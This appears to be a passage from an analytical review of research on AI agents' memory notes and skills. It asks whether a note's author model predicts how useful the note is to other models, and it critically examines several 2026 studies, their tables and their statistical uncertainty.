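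In the write probe, each model received a question and all but the last of the supporting facts, and wrote a short entry about the missing step. GPT-5.4-mini then answered the question from each model's entry and the known facts. Yang and colleagues counted a question as mismatched if any two of the answers differed. With two writers, 38.8% of HotpotQA questions, 35.3% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 52.0% of MuSiQue questions were mismatched. With seven writers, the shares rose to 65.0%, 64.7% and 64.0%.

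Some of this rise would occur even if all the writers were the same, because seven answers form 21 pairs that could disagree and two answers form only one. The seven writers also included the original two, so a question that was already mismatched would normally stay mismatched.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each note, whoever wrote it, leads to the usual answer with probability *q* and otherwise to an answer that no other note produces. The chance of a mismatch among *k* notes is then 1 − *q*ᵏ. A mismatch rate of 38.8% for two notes implies a *q* of about 0.78, which gives 82% for seven. The observed rate was lower, probably because some questions are easy enough that nearly any note leads to the same answer.

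The rise is therefore not evidence that the writers differ. Yang and colleagues do not report the necessary control, in which a single model writes seven notes from the same facts. They do report the gap between the best and worst answer to each question, which reached 55.6 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, but this gap also tends to widen as the number of notes grows. Because one model gave all the answers, the write probe can't reveal an interaction between writer and reader.

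A companion test held the author fixed. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote a standard memory in four ways, and six models answered from each version. Answers from different versions disagreed on 30.0% of HotpotQA questions, 20.8% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 71.3% of MuSiQue questions. The rewrites were supposed to keep the same facts, but the automatic filter required them to cover only a quarter of the key terms, so some may have lost information. Either way, a reader's answer could change between versions by the same author, so a difference between notes by two models need not be due to which model wrote them.

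### Do models read their own notes best?

Yang and colleagues had each of seven models read notes by all seven, including its own. The writer saw the question and some retrieved passages, and had to record the intermediate evidence without stating the answer. The reader then answered from the note. Scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the reader's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

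Models scored higher with their own notes than with other models' notes, by 13.7 points on HotpotQA and 25.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The average scores across all pairs were 29.7 and 38.8. If these averages cover all 49 writer-reader pairs, models scored about 41 with their own notes and 28 with other models' notes on HotpotQA, and about 61 and 35 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Some models being better writers can't explain these large gaps. A writer told to withhold the answer may leave hints that it can follow but other models can't. The gaps almost disappeared when trained models rewrote the notes for each reader, which suggests that much of the problem lay in how the notes presented the facts.

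But each dataset contributed only 34 questions. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 45 points, which is plausible when most answers are right or wrong, the average in a single cell has a standard error of about 8 points. One cell is therefore too little evidence for choosing a writer for a particular reader. The lead is more reliable because it averages over many cells, but those cells use the same 34 questions, and Yang and colleagues give no confidence interval for the lead.

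Three of the seven models were small GPT models from OpenAI, and when one of these read another's notes, the lead counts the two as a mixed pair. The averages therefore don't show whether an author label would have to name the exact model or only the company.

*Memory Transfer Learning*, in which coding agents did better with their own memories than with other models', has a similar result but is harder to interpret. Only its comparison between models matters here, since moving memories from one kind of task to another doesn't change their author. Even if there is no interaction between writer and reader, a reader may do better with its own memories because it is the best writer. Separating the two explanations requires a balanced exchange.

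*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) exchanges the writer and the reader of skills, and its results depend heavily on the task. Skills are developed through repeated cycles. In each cycle, an agent attempts training tasks, and the system collects patterns from its successes and failures and proposes a change to a skill. The system keeps the change only if the agent's score on a separate set of tasks improves. A reader later receives the full text of the finished skill in its system prompt. The results below are for spreadsheet tasks, in per cent, averaged over three complete runs of this process. The source is the model whose task attempts were used to develop the skill.

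| Source of the skill | Read by Qwen-3.5-4B | Read by Qwen-3.6-27B | Read by Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 14.6 | 40.8 | 50.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 21.1 | 40.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 33.0 | 81.7 | 63.4 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 23.0 | 76.0 | 76.6 |

The same-model lead in this table is 17.5 points, about as large as in the exchange of working notes. The skill from Qwen-3.5-4B helped that model a little, did almost nothing for the larger Qwen and cut Gemini's score by almost two thirds. Tang and colleagues examined the errors and found that the skill contained workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, such as single-line Python commands and rules for converting text. These helped the small model avoid crashes but kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. The skill also called for many separate diagnostic steps, which could use up Gemini's allowed actions before it finished.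 This is the reverse of the invented shortcut past the documentation, because here a weak model's sensible precaution harms a stronger reader.

The same calculation gives very different results for the other tasks on which all three models produced skills. The same-model lead was 4.4 points for questions about long office documents, −0.1 for web search and −3.8 for mathematics. In mathematics, these models did slightly better on average with each other's skills than with their own. For example, Qwen-3.5-4B scored 49.7 with its own skill and 62.6 with Gemini's.

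Across all five readers and five kinds of task, a transferred skill scored higher than the reader's own in 23 of 54 comparisons and tied in three. Giving every model its own skills would therefore often have been the worse choice, although many of the differences are small.

A skill can help another model while hurting the model that wrote it. On the office documents, the skill written by Qwen-3.5-4B lowered that model's score from 30.2 to 28.5 but raised the score of Qwen-3.6-27B from 42.1 to 52.9. Tang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lost track of the detailed search instructions in long documents and went back to its usual way of reading them, while the larger model followed the instructions. They conclude that discovering a useful procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities.

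### Writers whose skills help everyone

In other exchanges, the main difference was between good and bad writers. In *SkillCraft*, Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested skills written as code. For example, an agent that has to look up several cocktails can save a function that makes all the calls needed for one cocktail, then run it once for each name. The system checks a skill's syntax before saving it, reports errors when the skill runs, and rejects skills whose output is mostly empty.

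Claude, Gemini, GLM and Minimax each wrote skills for eight hard tasks, and all four models then used each set without being able to create new skills. With Claude's skills, every model completed all eight tasks and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. With Minimax's skills, token use ranged from 18% lower to 48% higher. Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of a skill's creator matters more than the ability of the model that runs the skill.

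The evidence on success rates is weak. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. The readers also had little room to improve. On the full set of 21 hard tasks, Claude succeeded 95% of the time without skills, and Minimax 86%. A writer–reader interaction is hard to detect when most scores are close to 100%.

The token counts vary more, and they don't depend on the writer alone. With Gemini's skills, Claude used 69.2% fewer tokens, but Gemini itself used only 14.8% fewer. This difference may come from the reader alone, since an agent that normally uses many tokens has more to save, or from an interaction between writer and reader. The numbers that Chen and colleagues discuss are not enough to tell which.

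A label saying "written by Claude" would have been a useful sign of quality in this experiment. But each stored skill also carries a count of its successful and failed runs. Once a skill has run a few times, this count measures its reliability directly, and the label adds less information. The label would be most useful for a skill that has no recorded runs.

*Work2Skill* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the swap test described earlier, in which the evidence stays the same and only the writer changes. People carried out 64 office and everyday tasks on a computer while a program recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each inspected the recordings and wrote skills, and each model then attempted the tasks with both sets of skills. Because people performed the original tasks, neither model's way of doing them could affect the evidence. The models chose which parts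 of a recording to look at, but that choice is part of writing a note.

A restaurant booking shows what such skills contain. The person in the recording had to reserve a table, look into fallback restaurants and save some favourites. GPT-5.5's skill warned that some fields may reset when the user moves between pages, and it left the final confirmation until after the fallback steps. The average scores for all 64 tasks, out of 100, were:

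| | GPT-5.5 does the task | Qwen3.5-9B does the task |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 74.73 | 24.27 |
| Skill by GPT-5.5 | 85.27 | 36.66 |
| Skill by Qwen3.5-9B | 75.81 | 34.11 |

GPT-5.5's skills were better for both readers, so a quality score would have been enough to choose between the two sets. In the decomposition, the effects are ±22.6 points around the average for the reader, ±3.0 for the writer and ±1.7 for the interaction. Because of the interaction, GPT-5.5's skills had a larger advantage when GPT-5.5 used them (9.5 points) than when Qwen did (2.6 points).

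Even the advantage of GPT-5.5's skills for Qwen is uncertain, because Qwen fully completed nine of the 64 tasks with them and eight with its own. With only two models, the experiment also can't show how often, in general, different readers would do best with different writers' skills.

### When the writer never changed

An exchange between models may vary something other than which model wrote the text. In *SKILLGEN*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) created a skill for each model by comparing its successful and failed attempts at a set of tasks. They then gave each of six models the other five models' skills on four benchmarks, for a total of 120 combinations. The transferred skill left the score unchanged or improved it in 70% of the combinations, and improved it by more than five percentage points in 42%.

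The 70% is generous because it includes some cases in which the reader received no skill at all. If a skill had failed an earlier test with the model it came from, Ma and colleagues treated it as empty and recorded every reader as unchanged, which counts as "not negative". In the other 30% of combinations, the skill made the reader worse, even though it had passed the test with its source model.

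Ma and colleagues found that the best source of skills was often not the strongest model. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, skills from Qwen-2.5-7B were the most useful on average. Without a skill, this small model completed 69% of the less familiar ALFWorld tasks in the main experiments, while GPT-5.4-Mini completed 93%. On ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, the best source was GPT-5.4-Nano.

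GPT-5.4-Mini wrote all of the skills, so this result does not show that weak models can be excellent writers. Ma and colleagues kept the writer the same so that differences in writing ability would not affect their results. The sources differed only in whose attempts GPT-5.4-Mini studied and which model tried out the drafts. A small model may be a good source because it makes more kinds of mistakes, which gives the writer more to warn about.

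An author label would have been useless here because it would have read "GPT-5.4-Mini" on every skill, helpful or harmful. The skills differed in which model acted in the trajectories and tested the drafts. The experiment is good evidence for recording that model, but it does not show whether writers differ.

The WikiSkill results have a milder form of the same problem. Changing the source in that experiment changed both the agent that attempted the tasks and the agent used to test each revision. The small model's workarounds probably entered the skill because that model kept running into the errors they prevent. A different writer studying the same failures might have recorded the same workarounds. The strong interaction on spreadsheets therefore supports recording where a skill came from, but it doesn't show how much of the effect a label naming only the writer would capture.

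SkillCraft and SkillGen appear to conflict over whether stronger models produce better notes because their models had different jobs. In SkillCraft, Chen and colleagues recommend collecting skills from highly capable models, which had to write working code. In SkillGen, Ma and colleagues found that weaker models were often the best sources, but these models only had to supply instructive attempts, and another model did the writing.

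### Why the results disagree

One difference between the experiments is the form of the entry. A function does the same thing whichever model calls it, and the reader only has to supply the right inputs. With prose, the reader has to work out what an instruction such as "then check" requires. This may be why Claude's code worked for every model, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Minimax's skills were also code and often increased the cost of a task.

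Readers also depended on the entries to different degrees. In the exchange by Yang and colleagues, the reader had to find the answer in another model's working note, so a fact that the note left unclear was hard to recover. An agent with a skill still has the task and its tools, and can sometimes ignore poor advice. A large advantage from having the same model write and read working notes therefore doesn't imply an equally large advantage for general lessons.

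The level of abstraction also matters. The WikiSkill results are the most informative here because the task changed while the method and the models stayed the same. The mathematics skills transferred well between models, but the low-level spreadsheet rules did not. Tang and colleagues attribute successful transfer to general procedures and harmful transfer to workarounds for one model's problems. This explanation fits their results, but they arrived at it after seeing the errors and did not test whether rewriting the spreadsheet skill in more general terms would remove the harm to Gemini.

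Checking entries before sharing them helps less than expected. The skill that reduced Gemini's spreadsheet score to 18.1% came from a process that accepted a revision only if it helped the source model. The skills in Work2Skill went to their readers without a trial run, yet all four pairings scored higher than the baseline without a skill. A trial with one reader shows that an entry works for that reader, but not how its usefulness depends on the pairing of writer and reader. SkillCraft's checks depend less on the reader because they test whether the code runs and returns complete data.

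Sample size and choice of measure explain some of the remaining disagreement. An interaction between writer and reader could easily go unnoticed in eight tasks with near-perfect scores, and with 34 questions a single pairing can look much better or worse than it is. WikiSkill's averages over three full runs are steadier, but the same-model leads compared above come from only three models.

### What the writer's name would add

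None of these studies compared choosing notes by the writer's name with choosing them by measured quality. The WikiSkill figures give a rough idea of what such a comparison might find if the label identified the source model. On spreadsheets, the three readers average 48.2% when the source of their skill is random, 59.4% when they all use skills from the best single source, Qwen-3.6-27B, and 63.8% when each uses the source that suits it best. Most of the gain comes from avoiding a poor source, which can be done with a quality score. Matching each reader to its best source adds the remaining 4.4 points. On mathematics, the three averages are 64.0%, 66.8% and 67.2%, so matching adds only 0.4 points.

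Even these gains are optimistic estimates, because the calculation selects the best source using the same scores it reports. A fair test would choose the pairings on one set of tasks and measure them on another. It would also include a rule that ignores model names and tries each skill on its intended reader, since this could capture the same interaction between writer and reader without a label recording the writer.

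Keeping such a table up to date takes work. A table for seven models has 49 cells, and an eighth model adds 15 more. If a provider replaces a model, the old model's row still describes the notes it wrote, but its column doesn't describe how the new model will read them.

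## When a weaker model uses a stronger model's notes

An obvious way to save money is to have an expensive model learn a task once and a cheap model repeat it using the first model's notes. This might work well because a stronger model succeeds more often and understands more about why its methods worked, so its notes should contain more that a weaker model doesn't know. But a stronger model might also leave out whatever it finds obvious, in which case its notes would work only for readers that find the same things obvious.

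The chance of missing a step grows quickly with the number of steps a note leaves out. Suppose a task has five steps that the note doesn't mention, and a model remembers each one independently. A strong model that remembers each step 98% of the time completes all five in 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% of its attempts. A weaker model that remembers each step 80% of the time completes all five in only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. If the note spelled out the steps and the weaker model carried out each one 95% of the time, it would complete all five in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of its attempts.

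Omissions alone can explain why a weaker model gains little from a note, but not why it scores lower than it does with no memory, since it would have had to remember the same five steps without the note. To lower the score, the note has to keep the model from doing something useful that it would otherwise have done. In the date example, the weaker model might have looked through a few rows without being told to, but "use library X, rewrite the parser, then check" reads like a complete procedure, so the model may do nothing beyond it.

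### Notes that helped only the model they came from

In their tests of MemCollab, Chang and colleagues compared a memory built from Qwen2.5-32B's attempts with others built from the attempts of two smaller models. They measured accuracy, as a percentage, on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH500 and GSM8K) and two sets of programming tasks (MBPP and HumanEval). The models are small and old by 2026 standards.

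| Reader and memory | MATH500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no memory | 52.2 | 85.4 | 47.9 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, own notes | 60.0 | 86.2 | 50.2 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, notes from Qwen2.5-32B | 50.6 | 86.6 | 48.6 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, no memory | 27.4 | 73.0 | 37.0 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, own notes | 29.2 | 63.2 | 47.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, notes from Qwen2.5-32B | 18.8 | 56.6 | 35.8 | 34.1 |

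Qwen2.5-32B's notes raised its own score on all four benchmarks, including from 63.8 to 69.6 on MATH500 and from 68.3 to 79.3 on HumanEval. Yet the smaller models did better with their own notes than with the 32B model's notes in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where the difference was 0.4 points.

The evidence that the strong model's notes did harm is more uneven. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B's score without memory had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three random seeds. If runs with notes vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, so the fall from 42.7 to 34.1 could easily be chance. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B answered only eight fewer of the 500 questions correctly than it did without memory, though 47 fewer than it did with its own notes. Llama-3-8B's fall from 27.4 to 18.8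 on MATH500 is harder to dismiss. But its HumanEval score rose with the strong model's notes, and on GSM8K even its own notes lowered its score by almost ten points, so it apparently has some trouble using notes of this kind, whichever model wrote them.

In another test, Chang and colleagues kept the attempts the same and changed only the model that summarised them. The summarising model compared attempts by different models, so it could see where a weaker one had gone wrong. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.4 on HumanEval when Qwen2.5-32B wrote the notes, 65.9 when it wrote them itself and 63.4 when Llama-3-8B did. These differences could again be due to chance, but there is no sign here that a strong model writes worse notes for a weak reader. The trouble may arise when a strong model summarises only its own successes, because it cannot see which steps another model would miss.

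### Finding the steps a skill leaves out

In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a strong model supplies the steps a skill leaves implicit, while a weak model skips them. They therefore take a skill that works for a strong agent and edit it until a particular weak agent can use it, without changing either model.

Both agents attempt the same 20 training tasks with the same skill. The strong agent gets up to five attempts at each, and Lan and colleagues drop any task it can't solve. A language model then turns each trajectory into a list of steps, giving each step a short description and one of six roles (setup, execution, validation, recovery, output or other). The model labels the strong and weak trajectories together, so the same step gets the same description in both.

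Lan and colleagues use graph edit distance to measure how much the two procedures differ. This is the lowest total penalty for matching one list of steps to the other. An unmatched step adds 1. A pair of matched steps adds 0 if both role and description agree, 0.5 if only the role agrees, 0.75 if only the description agrees, and 1 if neither does. They divide the total by the combined number of steps in the two lists to get a distance between 0 and 1. For example, two five-step procedures with a total penalty of 4 are 4/10 = 0.4 apart.

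A single number doesn't show what to fix, so a second model, the diagnoser, looks for specific gaps. The weak agent may have left out a step, done one less thoroughly, added a wrong one, changed the order or failed to load a skill it needed. The diagnoser groups gaps that recur across tasks and suggests a repair for each. A third model, the patcher, edits the skill, and the weak agent tries the tasks again. After at most six rounds of editing, Lan and colleagues keep the version that scores highest on 30 other tasks.

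One gap from their spreadsheet tasks closely resembles the "then check" of the date note. After editing a workbook, the weak agent, GPT-4.1-mini, recalculated the formulas, got no error message and stopped. The strong agent, GPT-5.4, reopened the saved file and looked at the cells it was supposed to have changed. The first repair was an instruction to recalculate. The weak agent followed it but checked the results no more carefully than before. In one task it only listed the file to see that it existed, and in another it read back the wrong row. The diagnoser then proposed that a report of zero errors should no longer be enough to finish the task. The agent would also have to read the cells named in the request, the first and last edited rows, one row in between or at an edge, and one cell that should not have changed.

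The tests covered spreadsheet editing (200 tasks), numerical questions about historical US Treasury documents (70) and data analysis (150). The table gives the weak agents' pass rates as percentages. EvoSkill is a rival method that revises a skill using only the weak agent's own failures.

| Task and weak agent | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Adapted skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 36.5 | 48.5 |
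| Spreadsheets, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| Spreadsheets, Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 26.0 |
| Treasury documents, GPT-4.1-mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| Treasury documents, GPT-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 27.1 | 30.0 |
| Data analysis, GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Data analysis, GPT-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Data analysis, Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

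The original skills improved the strong agents on every task, but the weak agent did worse with them than without them in six of the eight rows. The adapted skill beat the original in every row, by 4.7 to 23 points. Where the original did harm, about two thirds of that improvement only reversed the harm, which an operator could have avoided by withholding the skill. Compared with no skill, the adapted version gained four points or less in half of the rows. For GPT-4.1-mini on the Treasury documents, the gain was one question out of 70.

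The distances also complicate the hypothesis. In four of the six rows where the original skill lowered the pass rate, it also brought the weak agent's procedure closer to the strong agent's. GPT-5.4-mini's distance on spreadsheets, for example, fell from 0.227 to 0.111 while its pass rate fell by 8.5 points. Some of this convergence is trivial, since loading the same skill is a shared step. But the pattern fits the suspicion that a weak agent can drop its own approach, follow the outline of a better one and still miss the parts that made the better one work.

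Some of the repairs changed existing instructions. In Anthropic's published spreadsheet skill, the starting point for the spreadsheet tasks, the rule was always to write formulas into a workbook rather than calculated values. In the version for GPT-5.4-mini, this depends on what the user asked for. That version also includes a warning against overwriting sheets that only show the desired result. The warning is useful for this benchmark, but it hardly describes a step that every strong model would take without being told.

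Surprisingly, the adapted skills also helped GPT-5.4, the strong agent. Its pass rate on spreadsheets was 67.5% with the original skill, 76.5% with the one adapted for GPT-4.1-mini and 81.3% with the one adapted for GPT-5.4-mini. (The last figure is odd, because a single run over 200 tasks can only give multiples of 0.5%.) Lan and colleagues suggest that even a strong model performs an unstated step inconsistently and becomes more reliable when the skill states it. Another possibility is that the edits added information about this type of task that helps both models. At least some of that information applies beyond the benchmark, since GPT-4.1-mini also improved from 44.4% to 69.2% on a different set of questions about tables, though GPT-5.4-mini improved there by only two points.

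Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a strong agent that can solve the training tasks, and that it does little for failures caused by a missing ability rather than a missing step.

### When advice is too abstract to follow

*Agent Memory Distillation* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, 2026) also studied small readers, mainly models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. These models rarely succeed alone, so they have few good attempts to learn from. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python to operate simulated apps, Qwen3-4B completed 14.9% of the tasks without memory and 16.1% with a memory of its own attempts. A stronger teacher, here GPT-5-mini, can supply the successful attempts that the small models lack.

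Simply giving the student the teacher's lessons worked poorly. Qwen3-4B's score on AppWorld fell to 10.7% with teacher memory in ReasoningBank's format, although another student, Gemma4-E4B, rose from 24.4% to 30.4%. Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with advice to log in before starting a playlist. The advice is correct, but the student doesn't know how to log in.

Their own memory stores entries at three levels. A workflow entry describes the overall plan, including preconditions and common mistakes, with placeholders for details such as email addresses. A subtask entry shows the code the teacher ran for one part of the job, such as logging in, and the result. Workflow and subtask entries go into the prompt at the start. A function entry shows a correct call to one function, and the student sees it only after its own call to that function fails.

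With plans alone, Qwen3-4B completed 22.0% of the AppWorld tasks. Adding the subtask examples raised this to 47.0%, and adding the function entries raised it to 49.4%. When Kim and colleagues replaced the code in the subtask examples with a prose description, the score fell to 23.2%. For the overall plan, prose did better than code. Qwen3-4B apparently had more trouble writing code that did the task than understanding what to do.

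These gains may be inflated. Kim and colleagues' formal description uses the same set of tasks to collect the teacher's attempts and to test the student. If the experiments did the same, a student could have retrieved working code for the task it was being tested on, which would favour code over prose. This overlap might also help explain why two of the students beat their teacher on AppWorld. The gain was much smaller on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use in conversation, averaging 3.4 points across four students.

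Kim and colleagues also varied the teacher. The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks that each model completed.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-4B as student | Qwen3-8B as student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.9 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 29.8 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0 | 49.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.6 | 38.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 47.0 | 58.9 |

The larger student did better with stronger teachers. This pattern didn't hold for the smaller student, Qwen3-4B, for which DeepSeek V4 Pro was a much worse teacher than GPT-5-mini despite solving far more tasks itself. The gap between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5 as teachers for Qwen3-4B was only about four tasks out of 168, which means little. Every teacher was still much better than none, so the weaker models did benefit from the strong model's knowledge once the memory included worked examples.

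### Strong notes that did help

Some experiments found large benefits without any special adaptation. *Exploring the Pre-Conditions for Memory-Learning Agents* (Shah, Veerendranath et al., 2025) tested a method that extracts reusable workflows from earlier web tasks. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models gained very little from workflows they had extracted themselves, but workflows extracted by a strong GPT model raised their success rates by 64–87%, presumably in relative terms. These models, which are now old, were better at following useful workflows than at writing them.

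Shah and colleagues also tried breaking the workflows into finer steps and introducing them gradually. This cut computation by 58.2% but did little for correctness. This result and one from Kim and colleagues suggest that more detail doesn't always help a weaker model. When Kim and colleagues retrieved five subtask examples at a time instead of one, Qwen3-4B's score dropped from 49.4% to 33.3%, probably because the additional examples fitted the task less well.

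*Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* reports gains of up to 15 percentage points for a weaker model, Llama 3.2 3B, and up to 7 for a stronger one, Qwen 2.5 7B. The experiment moved memory from programming to mathematics and did not test the effect of having a stronger model write the memory, so the results do not show that weak models benefit most from other models' knowledge. Llama's larger gain may only reflect that a weaker model has more room to improve. When the models could only retrieve stored content, without adding to it, the benefit over no memory was limited.

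The best recent evidence for using a stronger model's notes comes from *SkillAdam* (2026), which improves a skill by testing each revision on sample tasks. It developed the skills with GPT-5.5 as the agent, and GPT-5.4-mini then used them unchanged. "Retained" is the smaller model's score with the skill as a percentage of the larger model's.

| Task | GPT-5.5, no skill | GPT-5.5, with skill | GPT-5.4-mini, no skill | GPT-5.4-mini, with skill | Retained |
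|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 77.7 | 87.5 | 75.9 | 78.9 | 90.2% |
| Document images | 78.8 | 92.3 | 71.4 | 91.2 | 98.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 41.8 | 81.1 | 36.1 | 65.0 | 80.1% |
| Household tasks | 83.6 | 89.6 | 73.1 | 82.8 | 92.4% |
| Mathematics | 37.6 | 67.7 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 48.9% |
| Treasury documents | 33.1 | 72.1 | 22.1 | 55.8 | 77.4% |

GPT-5.4-mini retained 81.3% of GPT-5.5's score on average, but this measure mixes the effect of the skill with the ability of the model. On web questions, GPT-5.4-mini retained 90.2% of the score but gained only three points from the skill. In mathematics it retained less than half, yet the skill more than doubled its score. Comparing gains is more informative. The skills added an average of 23.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 18.9 for GPT-5.4-mini, so the smaller model got most of the benefit, and it gained more than GPT-5.5 on document images and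 household tasks.

This seems to directly contradict Lan and colleagues, who also tested GPT-5.4-mini on spreadsheets and Treasury documents and found that skills made for a strong reader lowered its score. The agents' set-ups differed, but so did the skills. Lan and colleagues began with published, general-purpose skills, including one on finance and one on searching text. *SkillAdam* built its skills from trials on the benchmark itself and kept a record of what had gone wrong and which fixes had worked. Such a skill contains many instructions that were added because a strong model failed without them, and a weaker model would probably have failed without them too.

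A weak source may be useful for the same reason. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that skills based on weaker models' attempts transferred better than those based on stronger models', and that skills based on several models' attempts transferred better still. But a weak source is not always best for a weak model. In the spreadsheet exchange by Tang and colleagues, the smallest model did better with either larger model's skill than with its own.

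### Testing with each reader

Anthropic already advises skill authors to expect such differences and to test a skill with every model they plan to use. It suggests checking whether the skill gives enough guidance for Haiku, its fast and cheap model, and whether it explains too much for Opus, its more powerful one. It also recommends exact instructions where a mistake is dangerous, as in a database migration, and more freedom where many approaches would work.

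OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* lists skipped steps among the typical faults that appear when a developer changes a skill. It recommends testing the steps an agent took as well as its final output. Examining the steps is the right approach when a weaker model uses a stronger model's notes, because an agent can skip a check and still happen to produce a correct file.

The problem may grow as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, a skill is currently a detailed plan for doing something, but a description of the desired result may eventually be enough, with the model working out the rest. Such skills would suit the newest models but leave a cheaper model with even more to work out.

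### The date note, rewritten

The original note told its reader to use library X, rewrite the parser, "then check". A version for the cheaper model could read as follows:

> Some offices write the day first and others the month first. A date such as 03/04/2025 is valid either way, so the script can finish without an error and still be wrong. To find which order each office uses, look in its file for a date with a number above 12, which must be the day. Set that order explicitly. In Python, `datetime.strptime("03/04/2025", "%d/%m/%Y")` gives 3 April, and `"%m/%d/%Y"` gives 4 March. Then reopen the saved file and, for each office, read the first row, the last row and five rows whose dates would be valid either way. Sort these rows by order number. If the dates ever go backwards, the import has failed, whatever the script reported. Correct the day and month order, rerun the import and check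 the saved file again. If the order is still unclear, ask the office.

Step 3 includes the check that the strong model made but did not mention. Reopening the file also prevents GPT-4.1-mini's mistake of treating the absence of an error as success. The line of code is there because Kim and colleagues found that small models use worked examples better than descriptions. The note no longer includes Library X, because the standard library does the job and nothing in the sales files was a reason to prefer another.

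The new note is many times longer than the old one and could fail in other ways. The cheaper model might follow the steps mechanically in a file where every date is already unambiguous, or it might fail at the comparison with the order numbers. The company would need to test the cheaper model on a few files with known dates, using the new note, the old note and no note. It should also test the new note on the strong model, since the results of Lan and colleagues suggest that the strong model might become more reliable too.

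### The name, the strength or the missing steps

This rewrite required the strong model's trajectory, which shows the comparison with the order numbers, and some idea of where the cheaper model would go wrong. It didn't require the name of the model that wrote the original note.

A helpful skill and a harmful one can carry the same model's name. *SkillAdam* tested its own skills and those from an earlier method, SkillOpt, that also used GPT-5.5, so both would be labeled "GPT-5.5". On the household tasks, both methods' skills helped GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4-mini scored 82.8 with one method's skill and 66.4 with the other's, compared with 73.1 without a skill. The 73.1 baseline comes from a different study, so the harm is less certain than the 16-point difference between the two skills.

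The author's strength is somewhat more useful, but mainly as a reason to test the notes. A large gap in strength between writer and reader makes unstated steps more likely, but it doesn't show which steps are missing. It can also mislead, as it would have for an operator choosing between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5-mini as a teacher for Qwen3-4B. The skills that Lan and colleagues adapted were published by Anthropic and third parties, and they counted as strong because they worked for GPT-5.4, not because of their author's strength.

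A list of the missing steps is the most useful of the three because someone can act on it. It has to be written for a particular reader, and it should include both the steps to add and the instructions that don't suit that reader. Producing it requires attempts by both models, or at least the strong model's trajectory and a test of the weak model.

Knowing which model wrote a note could save some of this work if a model tended to leave out the same things in all its notes. An engineer who found a missing check in one note could then look for the same omission in that model's other notes before a weaker model ran into the problem. GPT-6 Astra's failure to mention closing the gripper suggests that such habits exist, but none of these experiments measured how consistently a model leaves out the same things.

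## Agreement between notes and repeated rewriting

Knowing which model wrote a note can be useful even if no single note is badly biased. When several notes agree, the strength of that evidence depends partly on which models wrote them. After other models have merged or reworded a note, its content may depend more on them than on the model that first wrote it.

### How much ten notes are worth

If one model wrote ten notes recommending library X, they may record a single habit and be worth little more than one note.

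Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent notes. Suppose the errors in the notes all have variance σ², and the errors in any two notes have correlation ρ. The average of *n* notes then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent notes would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For ten notes with ρ = 0.6, this gives 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent notes. Collecting more notes hardly helps, because *m* cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

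The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates but only a rough guide for true-or-false claims. For those claims, the odds are easy to calculate when the notes are either fully independent or all copied from one. Suppose an office is equally likely to write dates with the day first or the month first, and each note about its format is right 70% of the time. If ten independent notes agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If nine of the ten only repeat the first, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for a single note.

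The closest measurement comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on Fermi estimates (rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up). Errors in two answers by the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions, so 30 answers were worth about 1.08 independent ones. On any one question, a model's answers scattered almost independently around its own average, so asking again averages out the scatter but leaves the error the model always makes. Ten notes based on ten different trajectories would probably do somewhat better than ten repeated answers, since the evidence would vary too.

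### Different models often make the same mistakes

An author label would show that one model wrote all ten notes. But even if the labels showed ten different models, the notes would not count as ten independent ones. In the Fermi estimates, errors by different models had a correlation of 0.591. By the formula, ten answers from ten models are worth about 1.6 independent answers, compared with 1.1 for ten answers from one model.

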